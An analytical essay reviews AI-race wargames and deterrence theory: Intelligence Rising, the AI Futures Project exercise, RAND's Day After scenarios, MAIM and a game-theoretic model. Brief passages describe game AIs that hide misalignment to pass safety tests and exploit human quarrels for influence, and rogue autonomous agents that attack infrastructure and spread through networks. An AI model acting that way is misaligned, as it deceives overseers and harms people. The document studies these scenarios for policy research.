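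China attacked Alphabet's servers with cyber weapons and its headquarters with conventional forces. The Americans offered to submit to China if that would stop the race, but their dice roll failed, so they defended Alphabet while it tried to finish. Alphabet had one unit of talent left and failed its roll too. A newly elected American president retaliated with nuclear weapons. China still won the race, spent years on safety checks, deployed a safe system and used it to establish Communist rule over the world.

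The rules partly explain this. Because a three-point lead won the game, China's hidden build-up gave the Americans a deadline, and the two sides could not win together. One American player said afterwards that he would like a version with a shared victory. But no rule made the Americans break a treaty they had proposed themselves. The same player was unnerved by how easily he had given up on cooperation for a slim chance of winning, and concluded that a Chinese victory would have been better than everyone losing. Inspectors might have caught Alphabet sooner and reassured the Americans about China, but the players had put their effort into getting signatures.

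### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The exercise that fed into AI 2027 covers a much shorter period. In its current form, it starts after China has stolen an American model, with superintelligence perhaps nine months away. Players take the parts of governments, AI companies and others. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a participant's account of a session set at the pace of AI 2027. The writer, who played a rogue AI, mentions an American president, his chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community.

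That last role, which somebody plays throughout, is the main difference from Intelligence Rising, where players mostly learn through a dice roll at the end whether an AI is safe. In one session this player drew the AIs' goals from a range that included aligned, misaligned and mixed ones. The AIs advised the other players and could exploit quarrels between humans to gain influence. The American companies' safety tests missed the danger because they checked for blatant misbehaviour, which these AIs avoided.

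One participant has compared two variants of the game. In the first, a competent American government that feared losing control of AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the competent government with that fear, the others behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. China had less compute than America and little to offer an American government that didn't share its fears. Even trading partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's proposal, because they were afraid to oppose America. This fits AI 2040, in which the deal starts with an American president. But the comparison rests on two sessions, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played the second one more aggressively.

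The second session also showed why Taiwan can become more important during a war. After missiles destroyed much of the world's stock of AI chips, one month of Taiwanese production equalled a larger share of the remaining stock. An Intelligence Rising facilitator who tracked compute only as part of a general research score would probably miss this. At a player's request, the designers later added a separate mechanism for compute.

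The AI Futures Project does not report how many invasions and world wars occurred in its runs, so its results are even harder to compare across sessions than the facilitators' recollections.

### Westerners in the Chinese role

Of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe, eight online and one in Singapore. Players tended to be young, well educated and affluent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that many of them were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and that it isn't clear whether the more confident players were more accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican, so they are unlikely to do better at playing a member of China's leadership.

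This matters because several findings concern China's behavior. Players played China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and more predictable. The games China won were often those in which teams had reduced AI risks the most. The facilitators are more accepting of a Chinese victory partly because of this pattern.

The pattern has other explanations. People who know little about Chinese politics but care about AI safety may fill the role with their own priorities. The rules also help make China look steady, since only the American government faces elections and nationalisation is harder for it than for China. A Chinese leader who had to worry about rivals in the party, provincial governments or a slowing economy might look much less consistent. The player who schemed through the Singapore Agreement portrayed China very differently, and thought afterwards that real officials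 would care more about their own positions at home than about the country's image abroad.

Players also chose to have the Chinese government and its technology company act as one. The two teams often sat at the same table and planned their moves together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate. American companies deceived their government much more often than the Chinese company did. It's impossible to tell from the games whether this is an accurate picture of the two systems or a stereotype the players shared.

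Organisers could avoid the acting problem by not having anyone play China. In the RAND exercises that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran, players sit on a simulated committee of the American National Security Council, and the organisers script China's moves. That makes sessions easier to compare, but it replaces the players' assumptions about China with the organisers'. Games with Chinese players would test those assumptions more directly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they would like to compare their results with games in other parts of the world.

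### The designers' influence

The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, interpreted the players' moves and wrote the article. They also exchanged lessons as they went, so their agreement is not independent evidence. They recruited groups mostly by word of mouth. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually concerned about AI risk, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The article treats this expertise as a source of realism, but it also meant that many players arrived with the same view of the problem as the designers. In almost every game somebody championed AI safety, which the facilitators admit could reflect the players' own leanings.

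Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the game is meant to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, so that players would leave thinking it might be faster than they had assumed. The designers told players about this bias after every game. Avin and colleagues defended the choice in 2020, arguing that nobody can realistically act out the politics of 2050 or 2100, and that leaders would need the practice if AI did transform the world within decades.

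In the *Futures* article, the facilitators add that the game's accelerated pace of technological change proved more accurate than they had expected. This is a good answer to critics who thought the technology was fanciful, but it doesn't show that the game's political assumptions are right, such as the idea that a large enough lead in cyber power lets one country win outright.

The designers also kept the cast small, because when they tried adding teams with neither advanced AI of their own nor the power to regulate it, those teams barely affected the outcome. But they concede that their choice of large companies missed the start-ups that went on to build many of the best systems, and that the game handles openly published models poorly.

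The time limit may have the largest effect on diplomacy. Even with only four turns, a five-hour game leaves about 75 minutes per turn for two years of policy, including the rules, the dice and the facilitator's updates. Real negotiators have months and large staffs, so some of the treaties may have failed because of the format. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to make the game shorter and that it "just doesn't work". He and his colleagues recommend narrower games on particular risks and, where funding allows, full-scale war games that last for days. They present Intelligence Rising primarily as a teaching tool, and they want other teams to design and run their own games so that researchers can see which patterns recur.

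## RAND's Day After exercises: the view from the White House

In RAND's Day After exercises, unlike in Intelligence Rising, all the players are on the American side. They play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency, and have to recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI.

RAND developed the Day After method for dangers other than AI. It used the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons, and later information warfare. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six exercises from the first half of 1995, in which players faced information warfare during an imagined conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia.

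In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the format suits AGI because its effects could be very large, but nobody can say what form they will take. Washington therefore probably won't deal with most of them in advance. They expect American policy to develop through incidents that force the government to respond. Each scenario therefore combines an immediate crisis with a sign that AI has reached a new stage.

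### How a session works

A session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. A facilitator acts as National Security Advisor and leads the meeting. Each player takes a post on the committee and speaks for that post's interests, but doesn't have to imitate any real official. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the briefing mentions a change, players assume that politics, technology and the weaknesses of American computer systems are much as they are today.

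In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on the crisis and answers questions. The players work out what it means for national security, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and settle on advice for the president. A second briefing then updates the crisis, which has usually worsened, and the players advise the president again. At the end they reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

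A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts later search the notes for the judgements that the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the playbooks, or plans written in advance, that they wanted. Analysts who look for missing capabilities and plans will nearly always find some, because players can request them without giving anything up. The disagreements between players are therefore more informative than their requests.

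Girven had counted 52 sessions by October 2025, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time and averaged about 13 players each. RAND now counts hundreds of simulations. Its reports on single scenarios draw on far fewer. The ten simulations that Shenk and colleagues ran on an AI-designed virus are among the larger sets.

### Two Moonshots: whose AGI, and how soon?

Predd and colleagues ran Two Moonshots six times. The scenario begins with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

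The committee now has two technical claims to judge. China's timetable implies that AGI is possible within a year, and the American company says it has already built it. If the company is right and China keeps to its schedule, America is ahead by the rest of that year, and the committee has to decide how to use the lead. But the lead may not exist if the company is exaggerating, which it has a reason to do because it wants government help. Players concluded that the government needed to understand advanced AI, at home and abroad, well enough to check such claims itself.

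Players also discussed what was holding American companies back, and many recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. Players also suggested giving the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures would leave companies in charge of their own research, so they fall well short of the merged national project that Aschenbrenner expects. Sharing classified data would also make the theft of a model more damaging, because a model can retain some of what it was trained on. If Aschenbrenner is right that the companies can't keep secrets from Chinese intelligence, the classified data would be less secure with them than with the government.

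Players divided mainly into those who feared falling behind China and those who feared AI itself. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted the government to respond so fast that it would have to bypass its normal procedures.

Better intelligence about the Chinese programme would not have settled this argument, because players could agree on what China was spending and still disagree about what AGI would let China do and how long America would be unable to match it. Aschenbrenner assumes that AGI would give a decisive advantage, while the players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether it did.

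The order of the briefings may have affected the players' advice. They learned of the American system only after discussing the Chinese threat, so they had reason to see it first as an advantage in a race and only then as a possible danger. RAND could test this by giving some groups the company's announcement first.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 sessions on a different scenario, economic disruption from AI, held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in almost every session warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. They thought that adopting AI quickly to keep pace with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could lose economic and geopolitical ground, and they found no easy solution. By contrast, the briefings in Two Moonshots are about China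 and a company that wants help, which makes it easier to treat acceleration as a purely strategic choice.

Players in Predd and colleagues' exercises also recommended a framework for cooperation between the government and AI companies. Without one, the committee would have to decide how to work with the company while also trying to establish whether the company's claim was true.

### Cyber Surprise: American players consider theft and sabotage

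In AI 2027, a Chinese government that is falling behind steals an American model. Cyber Surprise puts Americans in a similar position, and some of them consider stealing a Chinese model.

RAND ran the scenario six times in 2025 and published its report in 2026. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about that report, describes groups made up of RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national-security officials.

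At the start, American intelligence discovers that China has an advanced AI system called LING MAO. It automates software engineering, including writing code, analysing it and fixing the flaws that hackers exploit. As LING MAO comes into operation, China repairs its systems at unprecedented speed, and the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks.

Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption to its computer systems just before a major typhoon, with chip production and communications under threat. The evidence points to Beijing but does not prove the Chinese government is responsible. The attacker could instead be an AI that its operators no longer control, or somebody else taking advantage of the confusion.

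Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, either sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting whatever access to Chinese networks America still had. Others raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared the balance of power would shift permanently, and thought this could justify acting despite the risk of retaliation.

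Losing access to Chinese networks puts heavy pressure on the American government to act quickly. Suppose its agencies have 100 ways into those networks, and LING MAO closes a tenth of the remaining ones each day. After a week, 48 are left, and after two weeks, 23. These numbers are invented, but any steady loss has the same effect. A government that isn't sure who attacked it can usually wait for more evidence, but here each day of investigation leaves fewer ways to act on the result.

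In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence chooses to wait for a better model before stealing one, but the players in Cyber Surprise had a reason to act early because their opportunity was shrinking.

The two proposals for dealing with LING MAO, theft and sabotage, also conflict. A theft works best if China doesn't notice, because America can then keep its access and continue watching. Sabotage would probably reveal that access and lead China to close what remained of it, so attempting both at once might ruin the theft. A stolen copy could help America repair its own software, whereas sabotage would leave American banks and telephone networks as vulnerable as before. But theft would require moving the model's weights out of a network that was getting harder to enter.

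LING MAO first worries American intelligence by fixing Chinese software. Governments normally encourage one another's banks and hospitals to make such repairs, but these alarm the Americans because their security depends partly on being able to get into Chinese systems. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself leave another feeling less safe. If a Chinese government knew that Americans would react this way to better defences, it would have a reason to repair its systems in secret or to prepare for an American attack first.

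Not knowing who the attacker is makes sabotage more dangerous than it may have seemed to players who assumed Beijing was responsible. If the Chinese government was using LING MAO to attack American companies, disabling it might stop the attacks. If LING MAO's operators had lost control of it, they would be trying to contain it, and an American operation in the same networks could get in their way. If a third party was responsible, America would have attacked a country that had not attacked it, during an emergency in Taiwan.

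Players also lacked reliable information about how far comparable American models had progressed, although that progress should have had a large effect on their advice. If an American company had a system nearly as good, the government could use it to repair American networks and would have much less need to steal or destroy the Chinese one. The government's ignorance of its own companies makes it hard to tell whether America is ahead in Two Moonshots, and makes an attack on China look more necessary in Cyber Surprise.

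The players repeatedly asked for playbooks for protecting critical infrastructure, managing economic disruption and coordinating with allies. Such plans would also reduce the pressure to escalate, since a country that can keep its banks and telephone networks running has more time to find out who attacked it.

These six sessions are some of the best evidence that theft and sabotage appeal to Americans as well as to the Chinese officials in scenarios written by Americans. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising recall much the same. But showing interest in stealing a model during a two-hour exercise is very different from deciding to steal one. The players did not have to plan the operation, defend it to Congress or deal with China's response. The number of interested players is also unclear, because "many" and "several" could mean a majority or a vocal few.

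The crisis also doesn't require AGI. LING MAO is good at software and has no other reported abilities, yet it leads experienced people to consider attacking another nuclear power's computers. AI 2027 puts the most dangerous decisions after AI has taken over AI research. Cyber Surprise suggests that some of them could come earlier, while the two countries' systems are still fairly narrow.

RAND has since grouped Cyber Surprise with exercises on losing control of AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 sessions held between June 2025 and February 2026. The grouping gives more weight to the possibility that China might need help with LING MAO. Players tend to neglect that possibility because they prefer sabotage.

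### Robot Insurgency: when to call Beijing

Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth session had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in the third.

The first briefing describes a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The government can't tell who is behind it. A week later, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading through networks around the world. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

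In every session, players first tried to work out who was responsible and whether China was involved. Their plans for dealing with China depended on the answers.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | How they saw China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | As the enemy |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition | As a desirable member |
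| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | As a necessary partner |

Players recognised that they couldn't combine the first plan with the third, because America could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation on computer security. They therefore looked for measures that would be useful no matter who had attacked. They proposed strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

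Smith and colleagues do not list contacting Beijing among the measures they consider safe in every case, although there is an argument for including it. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and an early call might have helped establish whether China was a victim too. A player who suspected China could object that the call would reveal how badly America had suffered, or give Chinese leaders time to prepare their next move. Players also worried that China or another state might exploit the crisis, and asked for ways to deter this.

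The mood changed once the second briefing blamed AI agents, and players in all four sessions said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted Washington and Beijing to set up a private back channel about rogue AI before any crisis, so that officials would already be familiar with the danger. The agreement is more persuasive because the groups had such different backgrounds.

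It also came only after the briefing had told the players that China was not to blame. In a real crisis, the government might not learn this within a week, and might never be certain. In the meantime, it might move forces towards Taiwan on the assumption that China had attacked, and Chinese leaders would see those forces before they received any request for help. A back channel would therefore be most useful during the first turn, when players were least sure they wanted China as a partner.

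### What the script decides

RAND prepares both turns in advance. In Robot Insurgency, the committee will hear that an AI was responsible whether it recommends mobilising against China in the first turn or wants to call Beijing. No Chinese official reacts to either decision. In Cyber Surprise, players can recommend sabotage and accept the risk of retaliation, but nobody retaliates.

The exercises can therefore show an American committee's first reactions to a threat, but not how a conflict escalates. The record of the players' advice is compatible with several outcomes. If China had responded to the sabotage by attacking American power stations, some players might have concluded that they had gone too far, while others might have called for a larger attack. China might also have held back, and then the sabotage would look like a success.

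Using a fixed script lets RAND compare a group of officials with a group of analysts, and nobody has to play Chinese leaders. But the players interact only as members of the same government. Their discussions may offer some evidence of how a secretary of state would argue with a secretary of defence, and much less of how either would fare against Beijing.

The script also determines how threatening China is. In the three scenarios, China either begins a crash programme, develops an AI that shuts American spies out of its networks, or is one suspect among several. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes another seven sessions, in which China is more clearly hostile. It runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players who recommend a tough response are reacting to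 behaviour that RAND's writers chose. China offers a joint slowdown in both endings of AI 2027, but none of the four RAND scenarios begins with one, so they can't show how an American committee would respond to such an offer.

The choice of players also matters. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues started with officials whose offices worked on AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest in the subject, and people others recommended. They deliberately mixed technical experts with officials who had no technical background. The players are probably a good sample of those who would want to take part in such a meeting, but a real Principals Committee might include several members who had never thought seriously about losing control of AI. The committee also only gives advice, and nobody plays the president, who could reject it.

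Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and say their list of useful capabilities is incomplete. They slightly changed the scenario and its options between sessions, so the four groups did not face exactly the same exercise. They also say they would need many more runs of a scenario to judge which policies were best.

RAND's plans for further research would make the exercises more informative. Players might be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or start with better-protected infrastructure, which would test whether what earlier players asked for would help. If a group that can identify the attacker within hours no longer considers mobilising against China, there is a good case for funding that capability. If it still does, the danger comes from something other than uncertainty about the attacker, such as fear of what China will do next.

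Other RAND work, including a computer model and two more games, addresses the US–China rivalry more directly. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how national leaders deal with one another while their countries develop and adopt AGI. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, which is about when a country would use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival's AI, and how its beliefs about the pace of AI development affect that decision. Players in Cyber Surprise consider the same question, but only for the United States.

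The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used an AI agent to play the Chinese government in a July 2026 exercise set in the summer of 2027. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. This approach doesn't depend on Americans' ability to act as Chinese officials. But the documented operations include only those that were detected, and none took place when Chinese leaders believed they were about to lose a race to AGI.

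## Deterrence by sabotage: MAIM and RAND's models of the race

Some players in RAND's Cyber Surprise wanted to sabotage a Chinese AI system, although the United States had never warned China that it might. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think governments should give such warnings. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they argue that a country will give up a bid for AI dominance if it expects its rivals to wreck the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, at the time.

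### Why a bid for dominance invites attack

The argument starts with a government that learns its rival is close to superintelligence. The rival may be able to defeat everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. The government has a reason to stop the project in both cases, and a promise of peaceful use won't reassure it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that Russia would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States.

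They also think a capable government could do serious damage. Developers need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would have to spend time and money on the work while its competitors spent theirs on research.

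If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, Chinese officials who saw the United States move AI research behind military-grade security would conclude that it had begun a bid for dominance, and that they should attack before the defences were ready. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, which is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, since a rival that discovered a hidden project would assume the worst about its purpose.

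The threat has several levels. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks, all of which carry the threat of further military escalation. With the spying that comes before them, they form a ladder:

1. **Espionage:** a government finds out what its rival is building.
2. **Covert sabotage:** it secretly interferes with training runs, so that the models turn out worse.
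3. **Open cyberattacks:** it disables the project's computers and makes little effort to hide that it has done so.
4. **Physical attacks:** it destroys data centres or the equipment they depend on.

A government can use the lower steps to show growing alarm while its rival still has time to stop. The proposal also includes building data centres in rural areas, so that an attack on one would not kill civilians.

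MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the Cold War threat was to retaliate, while MAIM's is to strike before the rival finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage can deter a developer who never learns who was responsible, since the project fails either way. But an anonymous attack is a poor warning, because if the sabotage is hidden, the engineers may blame a bug and start the training run again.

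### When the threat deters

A developer will give in to such a threat only under certain conditions. Its rivals must be able to see what it is doing, and their sabotage must set it back far enough to matter. It must also know which actions would provoke them and have some confidence that they will leave it alone if it holds back, because a country that expects an attack anyway gains nothing from restraint.

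Even then, the threat of sabotage might not deter a country. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary from the same month as the original paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a country which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue.

Whether this objection holds depends on what the country can keep if it obeys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI dominance is worth 100 to a country and an ordinary AI industry is worth 30. If obeying means giving up AI altogether, the country has nothing to lose, and even a 5% chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If the country can keep its ordinary industry by obeying, and an attack would destroy it, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 30%. Hendrycks and Khoja have the second arrangement in mind.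 They would threaten sabotage against especially risky ways of developing AI, to give developers a reason to choose safer ones.

They also argue that deterrence can be useful even when it fails to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on defences instead of research. If it ignored several smaller attacks and refused to negotiate, other countries would have good evidence of its intentions before they escalated.

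### Can rivals see progress in time?

Jason Ross Arnold examines this condition in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Governments can watch chips, data centres and total compute fairly well, but advances can also come from new algorithms, new model designs and better use of data. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

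A government that relies on the visible signs can make two kinds of mistake. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and think it was racing to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late.

False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if the spies were good at their work. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid for dominance in any year. A government's intelligence service detects 90% of real bids, but also reports a bid in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. These rates are invented, but false alarms will be a problem whenever real bids are rare.

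The AI Frontiers critique also points out that researchers are spread across many companies and sites, and that China's political system makes its laboratories harder to infiltrate than American ones. Watching a laboratory can worsen relations, because a spy who can report on a rival's progress may also be able to steal its methods. Governments would also have reasons to spread false information about how far behind they were.

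Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty by letting each other verify where chips are and inspect data centres, with help from AI. Their reply is a fair answer to the charge that their theory creates the uncertainty, but a government that has to decide now still faces it, because inspections depend on cooperation that the two countries don't yet have. Until they cooperate, the threat to attack has to be based on ordinary espionage.

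### Does sabotage buy enough time?

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates RAND's doubt that either country could carry out the threat, arguing that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a much smaller operation against the data centres or suppliers of one dangerous project. This would be more practical if the developer needed a few enormous sites, as DeepCent does in AI 2027, than if it could spread its work over many ordinary data centres.

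A successful attack might also cause only a short delay. If sabotage slowed a project by 25% or 40%, as it does in AI 2027, work that needed 12 months would take 16 or 20. The delay is valuable if the attacker can use the extra months to reach an agreement, but if it spends them racing, sabotage becomes another way to compete. Physical attacks would do more lasting damage to equipment, but they would not erase the researchers' knowledge, and the developer would probably have copies of its models elsewhere.

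Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage can hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments have a more stable arrangement that they can verify. They don't claim it can prevent superintelligence forever. The delay has to be long enough for inspectors and diplomats to do their work, which is much harder to achieve than disrupting a single training run.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A government would have no options between watching a project and bombing it. Keeping sabotage possible conflicts with preventing the theft of model weights, because many of the measures that keep thieves out of a data centre also keep saboteurs out.

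### Are the red lines clear?

A red line is a threshold that one country warns another not to cross. *Superintelligence Strategy* sets it at an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than research in which AI helps people. Hendrycks and Khoja agree with their critics that "AGI" would be too vague a red line, because there is no consensus on when a system reaches it.

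Automated research may be nearly as hard to identify. In AI 2027, people at the American company have less and less to do, but the chips run the same way before and after the last researcher stops contributing. An inspector inside the company might notice the change, but it would not show up in satellite pictures. A company could also keep a few people involved so that it could claim its research was not fully automated.

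David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that countries with good inspections could agree on an earlier threshold if necessary. At the fastest pace the AI Futures Project considers plausible, a government would have little time to detect the work, debate the evidence, prepare an attack and issue a warning.

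*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, questions whether superintelligence is a threshold. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would probably lose little if an American company reached some definition of superintelligence a week earlier. The danger comes from a large gap, which could open quickly if one side automated its AI research first. On this view, governments would do better to watch the size of the lead. But a red line based on the lead would penalise a country for being good at AI, and American officials who want to extend their lead would be unlikely to accept it.

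Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line can work without being exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable" without a precise definition. But a vague red line is much harder to enforce when only the country crossing it can be sure it has done so, and a rival's automated research has no effect as visible as a blackout.

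### Is striking first tempting?

A government that suspects its rival is close to superintelligence can wait for better information or attack at once. The AI Frontiers critique describes how the pressure to attack could escalate. Each government fears being attacked if it seems close to success, so each has a reason to attack first, and each knows that the other has the same reason.

Critics of the theory at RAND describe a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country studies the other's research with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack. The attacker therefore has to move early, when it knows least about what its rival has achieved.

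Hendrycks and Khoja accept that uncertainty and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken attacks. They see this as a danger of racing and argue that their proposals reduce it, because governments would discuss their limits beforehand and start with small acts of sabotage. They expect countries with weak AI programmes to be particularly dangerous, because a country such as Russia might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

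The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call a threat to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply the same words to the pursuit of total dominance and describe sabotage as self-defence. They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect this to change as officials understand what it could do. Most of the world would see an attack before then as the bombing of a technology company.

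AI 2040 includes a similar threat, mutually assured compute destruction, but it comes after America and China have signed a deal, so it punishes violations that both governments have defined. Hendrycks and his co-authors would start with threats and hope to reach a deal later. The threats would therefore have to work during years when neither government had agreed on limits or could see much of what the other was doing. They argue that governments won't pursue verification unless forced to, and that a voluntary halt is worth little if nobody can stop those who break it.

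### Protecting data centres instead of threatening them

Mazarr prefers a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would improve its intelligence about foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. It would also make itself harder to hurt by dispersing, hiding and defending its data centres, and by preparing its power grid, hospitals and public for attacks by criminals or uncontrolled AI.

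Mazarr thinks well-protected data centres would calm both governments, since neither would have to fear a sudden attack. He compares them to the nuclear forces that kept the peace in the Cold War because they could survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy protection would instead alarm a rival, because the rival would lose its means of stopping a bid for dominance.

The disagreement is about how suddenly one country could pull ahead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with further delays while people test discoveries and build factories. In that case there would be no single moment when one country could disarm the other, and protecting data centres would carry little risk. But if automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months, that would happen inside the protected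 data centre, and the other country would have given up its chance to interfere.

Mazarr also observes that neither government seems to be preparing for such a moment. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and he reports that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja say it is safest to assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones. If Mazarr is right about current opinion, the deterrent isn't working yet, because a developer has little reason to fear sabotage by a rival that sees no emergency. He accepts that opinion could change, and that governments' beliefs will matter at least as much as the facts.

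### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models when two countries would choose to race at all, and leaves out sabotage. Each country decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risks. In the model, one of them is certain to develop AGI first.

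Four quantities determine the result:

- **A** is the value of being first.
- **B** is the value of being second. It is above zero, because the second country can still adopt the technology.
- **x** is the probability that a cautious country comes first against one that accelerates. It is less than one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- **c** is the cost that both countries suffer if either accelerates. It covers losing control of AI, misuse and war between the great powers.

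The study uses symbols for these values, so the numbers here are only an illustration. In this example, being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. If both hold back, each can expect 6, the average of 10 and 2. If only one accelerates, it can expect 8 and its cautious rival 4, before each subtracts the shared cost. If that cost is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first in each pair.

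| Illustrative payoffs, shared cost of 1 | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **United States accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If China accelerates, the United States gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. Accelerating is better in both cases, which makes it the dominant choice, and the same is true for China. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

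Now suppose both governments believe the shared cost is 3.

| Illustrative payoffs, shared cost of 3 | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **United States accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Mutual restraint is now stable, because a country that accelerated alone would lower its payoff from 6 to 5. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that stopped while its rival continued would lower its payoff from 3 to 1. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

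The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost exceeds what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting that cost. Abraham and colleagues write the condition for the dilemma as (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. With these numbers, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so accelerating is the dominant strategy when the cost is below 2, and restraint can last when it is above 2.

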